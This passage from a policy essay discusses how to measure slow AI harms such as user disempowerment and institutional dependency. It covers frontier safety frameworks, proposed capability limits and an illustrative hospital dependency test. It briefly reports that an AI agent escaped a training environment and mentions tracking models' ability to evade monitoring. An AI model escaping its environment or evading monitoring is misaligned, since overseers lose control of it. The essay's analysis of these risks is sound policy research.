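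Part of the rise could still come from which conversations people choose to rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 20 are worrying and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model makes fewer mistakes and the complaints fall to 100, the worrying conversations rise from 2% to 3.3% of the total, even though there are still only 20 of them. The researchers mention this possibility, and also that users may have become more willing to discuss their problems with Claude.

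Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favorably than average, except when there were signs, often including regret, that the user had acted against their own values. A company that relied on customer satisfaction to detect this harm could therefore mistake an increase in the harm for an improvement.

#### From one conversation in 1,300 to a billion users

If a billion people each had one conversation a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 760,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. It is unclear how many people would have these conversations, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately. If the same people had one every day, the total would be 760,000 people. If the conversations were spread randomly, about 24% of users would have at least one within a year (1 − 0.99924³⁶⁵), or roughly 240 million people.

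Even a reliable count of people would include some whom AI did not harm, because they would have kept the same false belief after talking to a friend or searching the web. If that were true in 700,000 of the 760,000 conversations, AI would have made the difference in only 60,000. Chatbots also correct false beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who found that conversations with AI could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. If chatbots corrected a false belief in one conversation in a thousand, corrections would outnumber severe distortions.

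Errors by the AI grader can also distort the results, as they can in OpenAI's estimates of emotional attachment. If the grader wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. But the researchers think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

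Mitchell and colleagues recommend treating a model as an intervention, like a drug, and using established psychological scales to measure its effects on people. An AI company could randomly assign some users a version of its model that is slower to agree with them, then survey both groups months later. This would show much more about cause and effect than classifying another million transcripts, though it would still measure effects only on individual users.

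It would also cover only some of the relevant harm. Under the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, losing a skill is not disempowering in itself. People who can no longer navigate by the stars are no worse off if they have GPS. A caseworker who can no longer assess a claim without AI might not count as disempowered either, although an office full of such caseworkers would be a clear case of institutional dependency.

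### Measuring the economy

The Economic Index comes closer to measuring systemic effects, since Anthropic uses it to study how AI is spreading through the economy. In June 2026 the company combined usage data with a survey of about 9,700 users. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Sixty-eight percent said they were learning more with AI, and people who delegated whole tasks to Claude were about as likely to say this as other respondents.

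The survey result is mildly reassuring about lost skills, but Anthropic acknowledges that people can lose skills while reporting that they are learning more. The experiments in which people did worse on fraction problems after losing their AI assistant are a reason to test skills directly. The respondents are also unusual, since about 30% work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% are women. Someone who lost their job to AI and stopped using Claude would probably not be in the survey.

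The Index also measures automation, counting a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a task and adds little or nothing, as with a request to translate a document. This is useful for studying work but a poor measure of influence. Translating a minister's speech would count as automation, though the minister loses no power by it. Long discussions with Claude about every decision would not count, even if the minister always takes its advice and may have lost a great deal of power as a result.

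Some of the most relevant figures on institutional dependency come from Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if that output doubled. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is not a typical employer, and people can check work without reading all of it, but a hospital or a court could calculate the same ratio.

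Changes may appear in hiring before they appear in unemployment figures. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. An organisation that stops recruiting beginners can look stable for years, until its experienced staff retire.

Official statistics on jobs, wages and tax revenue cover everyone, including people who have never used Claude. If wages fell as a share of national income, workers would probably be losing some leverage. But that share also changes with trade, interest rates and union strength, so researchers could not tell from it how much of the fall was caused by AI, let alone by one model.

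Gradual disempowerment is even harder to measure because researchers haven't agreed on what to count. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice subtle losses of control until they had given up their authority. It suggests that long-term studies or forecasting methods might detect the problem earlier, but only once the concept is clearer. Kulveit and colleagues say a main task for researchers is to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and none of the measures described here does that for a whole society.

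### Who can see the data

AI companies own most of the long-term records of how people use chatbots, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Outsiders can study conversations that users donate or share publicly, but these users may differ from those who keep their chats private. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) instead follows public Reddit posts about ChatGPT and proposes a method for monitoring them in real time. Such monitoring could reveal a new problem quickly, but only if users notice it and choose to write about it, so it would rarely detect a loss of skill that users are unaware of.

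Privacy rules also limit what the companies can measure. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so *Who's in Charge?* used rated conversations to look for a trend. Following the same people for years would produce better evidence, but it would also create a detailed record of their illnesses, relationships and doubts. The researchers published their instructions for the AI grader, so OpenAI or Google could run the same analysis on their own users without giving anyone the transcripts.

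Companies may not publish such results. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored how much detail developers and outsiders reported on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because the researchers searched for outside studies on these subjects, while release reports have to cover many others as well. But developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs had also declined over time. One person at a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

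The seven subjects all concern the model or the process of making it. Reuel and colleagues left out wider effects on society, such as inequality and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people deploy a model. So their review of social impact evaluations, though large, doesn't show how often anyone measures those effects.

### Are weapons and cyber tests any better?

Evaluations of weapons risk have some of the same weaknesses. Testers can't ethically let a novice try to release a pathogen with a chatbot's help, so they rely on substitutes, such as virology questions and the laboratory trial that gave Anthropic ambiguous results. The danger also depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to commit mass murder and how well DNA suppliers screen orders.

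Cyber tests are more direct because testers can watch a model try to break into a practice network. They still have to guess how many criminals would use the model and how quickly defenders would respond.

These tests still have the important advantage that they can show that a model is low-risk. If a model can't answer basic questions about viruses, it is very unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. A test of whether a model can do office work could rule out weak models in the same way, but it would flag every useful model, including those that never reduce anyone's influence, so a company could not base release decisions on it.

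Slow harms leave evidence as they develop, in millions of conversations and in the hiring records of thousands of companies, whereas there have been no pandemics caused with AI to study. An AI developer could use the evidence of a slow harm to correct a poor measure long before the harm became severe.

The companies also treat uncertainty about slow harms differently from uncertainty about weapons. Anthropic's rule for weapons required stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 even though the evidence was ambiguous. None of the three leading companies has a similar rule for ambiguous evidence about dependency or disempowerment.

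## How could the categories be extended?

Developers could add capability thresholds for a few of the omitted harms. Most slow harms need a different trigger, such as the share of a country's hospitals that rely on one model. The institutions that use AI would do much of the work, because they can find out what their staff can still do without it. EU officials could start extending the categories under the existing Code.

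In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed general limits on AI capability. Such limits could slow harms that nobody has named, but they would not show whether those harms were happening.

### Six designs

| Design | What triggers action | Who acts | What happens | Who proposes it or uses something similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category with a capability threshold | A test result | Developer | Stronger safeguards or a delayed release | Google DeepMind, for manipulation |
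| Research category with a deadline | A date | Developer | A threshold, or published reasons for not setting one | OpenAI, without the deadline |
| Usage threshold | Number of users, or share of a sector | Developer or regulator | A new assessment, or limits on further use | Anthropic, for sabotage; China's guidance |
| Regular societal reports | The calendar | Developer or public body | Publication only | Anthropic, in its Economic Index |
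| Wider incident reporting | A harm or near miss | Developer | A report to regulators and an investigation | OpenAI; the EU Code |
| Duties on institutions | Use of AI for important work | Bank, hospital or court | Exit plans, drills and training | EU financial rules |

Adding a new capability threshold would require the least change, because companies already have the staff and procedures for it. A threshold suits harms that depend on what one model can do or is inclined to do, such as having secret loyalties or persuading people not to check its answers. It doesn't suit gradual disempowerment, because every useful model would cross a threshold for doing office work well.

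Each new threshold also takes time from the people who test for weapons and cyberattacks before a release. That is a good argument against adding fifty categories but a weaker one against two. It applies less to the other designs, because most of the work they require happens at other times and economists or health regulators could do much of it.

OpenAI's Research Categories commit the company to study certain risks but set no deadline for finishing. To address this, a company could promise that within 18 months of listing a harm it would set a threshold, pass the problem to a named public body, or publicly explain why it had done neither. If OpenAI had made that promise about persuasion in April 2025, its deadline would have been October 2026.

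The EU's Code already requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But staff who must produce a measure by a deadline may choose whatever is easiest to count, so a company should be free to report that it found no good measure.

Usage thresholds would catch a harm that grows while the model stays the same. Under the Code, signatories choose when to run lighter tests, and user access is one of the suggested triggers. A company could repeat a short assessment each time a model gained another 100 million users. User counts are a crude guide, though, because a model that 200 million people use for recipes may create less dependency than one that 5,000 caseworkers use to decide benefits. Developers of open-weight models often can't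 count their users. A usage threshold would exempt most small companies, but not those that dominate an essential service such as ambulance dispatch.

Regular societal reports would not restrict releases, so companies may be more candid in them. A company has less reason to avoid looking for a problem if finding it can't delay a product. It could still stop publishing a measure once the results became embarrassing, so the reports should include the same measures every year.

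In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. The EU Code already sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The report must give at least approximate start and end dates and describe the chain of events. When a hospital gradually stops training junior doctors, there is no such incident to report. Regulators could come closer to detecting slow harms by also asking companies to report patterns of individually minor errors.

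The last design puts duties on the institutions that use AI, as EU law already does for banks. Chin gives a reason to extend this approach. In a gradual loss of control, the danger comes from AI being good at many tasks. People mostly want AI to have this ability, so developers can do little about the danger "upstream". Much of the work has to happen where organisations adopt AI and where people lose their jobs. Chin still considers action by developers necessary, but not sufficient.

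Duties on institutions would also make it matter less that no single developer controls the outcome. If one company refused to supply a hospital, a rival could supply it instead, but the hospital would have the same duties whichever model it bought.

### What EU officials could do without a new law

A company that signs the Code decides which of the risks found in its open search are systemic, but officials can influence the search. When a signatory compiles its list of possible risks, it must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, or other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The AI Office could therefore publish a paper on institutional dependency, with evidence and a suggested measure. Signatories would have to consider it, though they could still conclude that the risk was not systemic.

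If a company did include dependency, it could base its limit on what institutions can do rather than on what the model can do. It would then have to keep monitoring the risk after release. If the risk became unacceptable, the company could change its licences or usage restrictions, or withdraw the model. For example, it might stop hospitals from using the model for emergency decisions without a tested backup, but let everyone else keep using it.

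The evidence would not have to be complete, because the Code invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the available science doesn't yet allow a full assessment. It also requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year after a release and to consider how people will probably use their models over the next 12 months.

The main legal obstacle is still that a systemic risk must be specific to frontier capabilities, and older, cheaper models may cause much of the dependency. But the experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code regularly, perhaps every two years, and a review could add dependency to the compulsory list. This would mean less work for smaller companies than for large ones, because the Code lets smaller companies report in less detail and may exempt them from some reporting.

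### Dimensions instead of a fixed list

A long list of risks can be useful even if companies don't set a threshold for each one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) contains a catalogue of risk sources that companies can use as a checklist, so they are less likely to overlook one. The researchers put the catalogue in the public domain so that people writing standards could copy it, and warned that it was not exhaustive.

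A company still needs a way to decide which entries matter. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. They recommended that companies set criteria for what is in scope, explain how they look for new risks, and tie each threshold to the severity and likelihood of harm. Their examples of criteria include measurability and immediacy, so a company could follow this advice and still leave out slow harms, though it would at least have to explain its reasoning.

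Chin replaces the list with seven dimensions, which describe how a harm comes about:

- **Intent:** whether someone means to cause it.
- **Competency:** whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- **Entity:** whether people, AI or both cause it.
- **Polarity:** whether it involves one AI agent or many.
- **Linearity:** whether it follows a direct path or involves feedback and cascades.
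- **Reach:** whether it extends beyond the people directly involved.
- **Order:** whether it is a direct effect or a knock-on effect.

In Chin's summary, weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control have the same values on five of the seven dimensions. In all three, for example, a single capable AI leads to harm by a direct path, whereas gradual loss of control involves many agents and no direct path. A company that compared its framework's categories on these dimensions would notice that it had prepared for only one kind of causal path.

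Chin also proposes methods based on the dimensions. For harms without a direct path, Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, an engineering technique for finding dangerous interactions between parts that each work properly. For harms to third parties, Chin suggests algorithmic impact assessments.

But two people could easily classify the same harm differently, and Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective. The paper describes the competency and order of gradual loss of control as "variable" in one place, but as "competent" and "first-order" in its summary. It also treats the harm from biological weapons as mostly confined to the people directly involved, even though such a weapon could start a pandemic.

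Speed, reach and reversibility, which already appear in the EU Code, would be simpler to use. They could determine how a company handles each harm. The company would test for sudden, permanent harms before release. For harms that are slow but hard to reverse, it would decide early at what level it must act. For slow, repairable harms, regular reports could be enough.

Speed needs two entries, however, because a harm can build up slowly but take effect quickly. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. The shift to automated trading that made the crash possible had taken years. A hospital could also come to depend on AI over years, and the harm could occur on the first day of an outage.

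It would be a mistake to turn these dimensions into a single score. The scores below are illustrative, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Harm | Speed | Reach | Irreversibility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 100 |
| Cyberattack | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 25 |

Gradual disempowerment ranks above a cyberattack if the scores are added but below it if they are multiplied, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of how to combine the scores.

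### Limits on capability in general

A general limit on capability would not require a list of harms, which is useful when developers don't know what dangers to expect. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit in a November 2026 post quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would agree not to cross it until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI, for example by developing a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities soon, but said he didn't know what they would be and that developers might not be testing for them.

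The limit would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki expected the new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he was using natural logarithms.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea in their proposal for keeping people in control. OpenAI would make progress past each threshold conditional on "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argued that companies must share the same rules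 so that careful ones don't fall behind. It said that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, had set it back against competitors.

Comparing companies by perplexity is hard because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1 in 16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is only 4, though it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Measuring perplexity per character would remove this particular problem.

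Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own trend in pretraining loss, which is another way of expressing perplexity. But he identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on this measure.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effort, without making the model any weaker. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies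 towards more reinforcement learning, which he believes carries a greater risk of misalignment.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that AI's share of the work of developing new models and people's ability to monitor them deserve at least as much attention as performance. These measures would make the limit harder to avoid, but they all concern AI and its developers, so none would reveal that a court could no longer check its own judgments.

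A general limit could still slow such harms. In a hypothetical example, AI can do half of all office tasks and 20% of offices use it for everything it can do, so it does 10% of the work. Over the next two years, adoption rises to 60% of offices. If a limit holds capability steady, AI then does 30% of the work. Without the limit, AI becomes able to do 80% of tasks and does 48% of the work. The limit prevents almost half of the increase, but AI's share still triples.

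The extra time helps only if institutions use it. Pachocki's proposal would lift the limit when people became better at monitoring models, even if hospitals and courts had become more dependent on AI in the meantime. Altman and Brockman allow for a broader condition, saying limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Neither they nor Kaplan proposes a measure of human abilities, but a test of what institutions can do without AI would be one.

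### A category for institutional dependency

The entry below shows what such a category might look like for hospitals. The numbers in the entry and in the test that follows are illustrative.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Patients die or suffer serious harm because hospital staff can't do or check urgent work without a particular AI system or supplier |
| Threat model | Hospitals adopt a model, cut staff and stop practising unaided work; then the model fails, the supplier withdraws it, or it makes errors that nobody notices |
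| Indicator of capacity | Share of normal urgent work that staff complete in a 72-hour drill without their main supplier, using any backup they have |
| Indicator of checking | Number of serious errors staff find, without AI, in 200 old cases |
| Trigger for a hospital | Capacity below 80%, or at least 10% fewer errors found than when the hospital adopted AI |
| Trigger for a supplier | Its customers that have reached the hospital trigger provide over 10% of a country's urgent care |
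| Hospital's response | Restore the missing capacity or skill within six months; no new urgent uses of AI until it passes |
| Supplier's response | Keep the old model available for 12 months; no expansion into new urgent uses in that country's hospitals |
| Responsible body | The health regulator sets the triggers, sees the results and enforces both responses |

For example, a network of ten hospitals might read 3,000 urgent scans a day. It used to employ 150 radiologists, who each read 20. With AI, each can read 50, so the network now employs only 60. In the drill, these 60 work overtime and read 25 scans each, or 1,500 in total. That is 50% of the normal load, so the network fails.

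The network could pass the drill by employing 96 radiologists, who at 25 scans each could read 2,400, or 80% of the load. At $400,000 each, the extra 36 would cost $14.4 million a year, or 40% of what the network saved by cutting 90 posts. A backup model from another supplier would be much cheaper. If it let each radiologist read 45 scans, the 60 who remain could read 2,700, or 90% of the load, and the network would pass without hiring anyone.

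The network might still fail the test of checking. When it adopted AI, its radiologists found 170 of the 200 errors. Now they find 120, and they need to find 154 to pass. The backup model would not help them find more.

Regular practice without AI could be a fairly cheap remedy for lost skill. Suppose each radiologist works without AI on one day in ten. They would read an average of 47 scans a day instead of 50, so the network would need 64 radiologists instead of 60. Nobody knows whether that much practice would be enough, but the network would find out at the next test.

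During a drill, a separate team should keep watching the AI's output and step in if the staff miss an emergency. The regulator should keep the date secret so that managers can't bring in extra doctors. Small hospitals should pool their results, because chance alone could shift a detection rate of 60% by about 7 percentage points either way in a test with 200 errors, and by about 21 points in a test with 20. Pooling would also reduce the cost to each hospital.

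The supplier trigger covers a danger that no single hospital can see. If the network provides 4% of the country's urgent care, its failure alone would not set off the trigger. But if other hospitals that rely on the same supplier have also failed and provide another 7%, the total is 11% and the supplier must act. The developer could still release its new model to everyone else. The trigger is much less restrictive than a weapons threshold can be, but it does let evidence about institutions change where a company deploys a model.

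It also keeps the company from judging a social question alone. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement, and that under the EU AI Act a company's safety team or managers shouldn't make the moral judgement by themselves. Here the developer would supply facts about its model and customers, and the regulator would consult patients and staff before deciding how much lost capacity was too much.

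The entry would give misleading results in places that never had enough doctors. Suppose a rural network could read only 500 of its 1,000 daily scans before it adopted AI, and now reads them all. In the drill it reads 450. That is 45% of today's load, so it fails, although AI has made its patients much better off and its staff have lost little of their old capacity. Measured against its capacity before AI, the network would score 90%, a clear pass. The regulator could use that comparison for understaffed hospitals and still require a backup supplier, because their patients now rely on a service that the staff could never provide alone.
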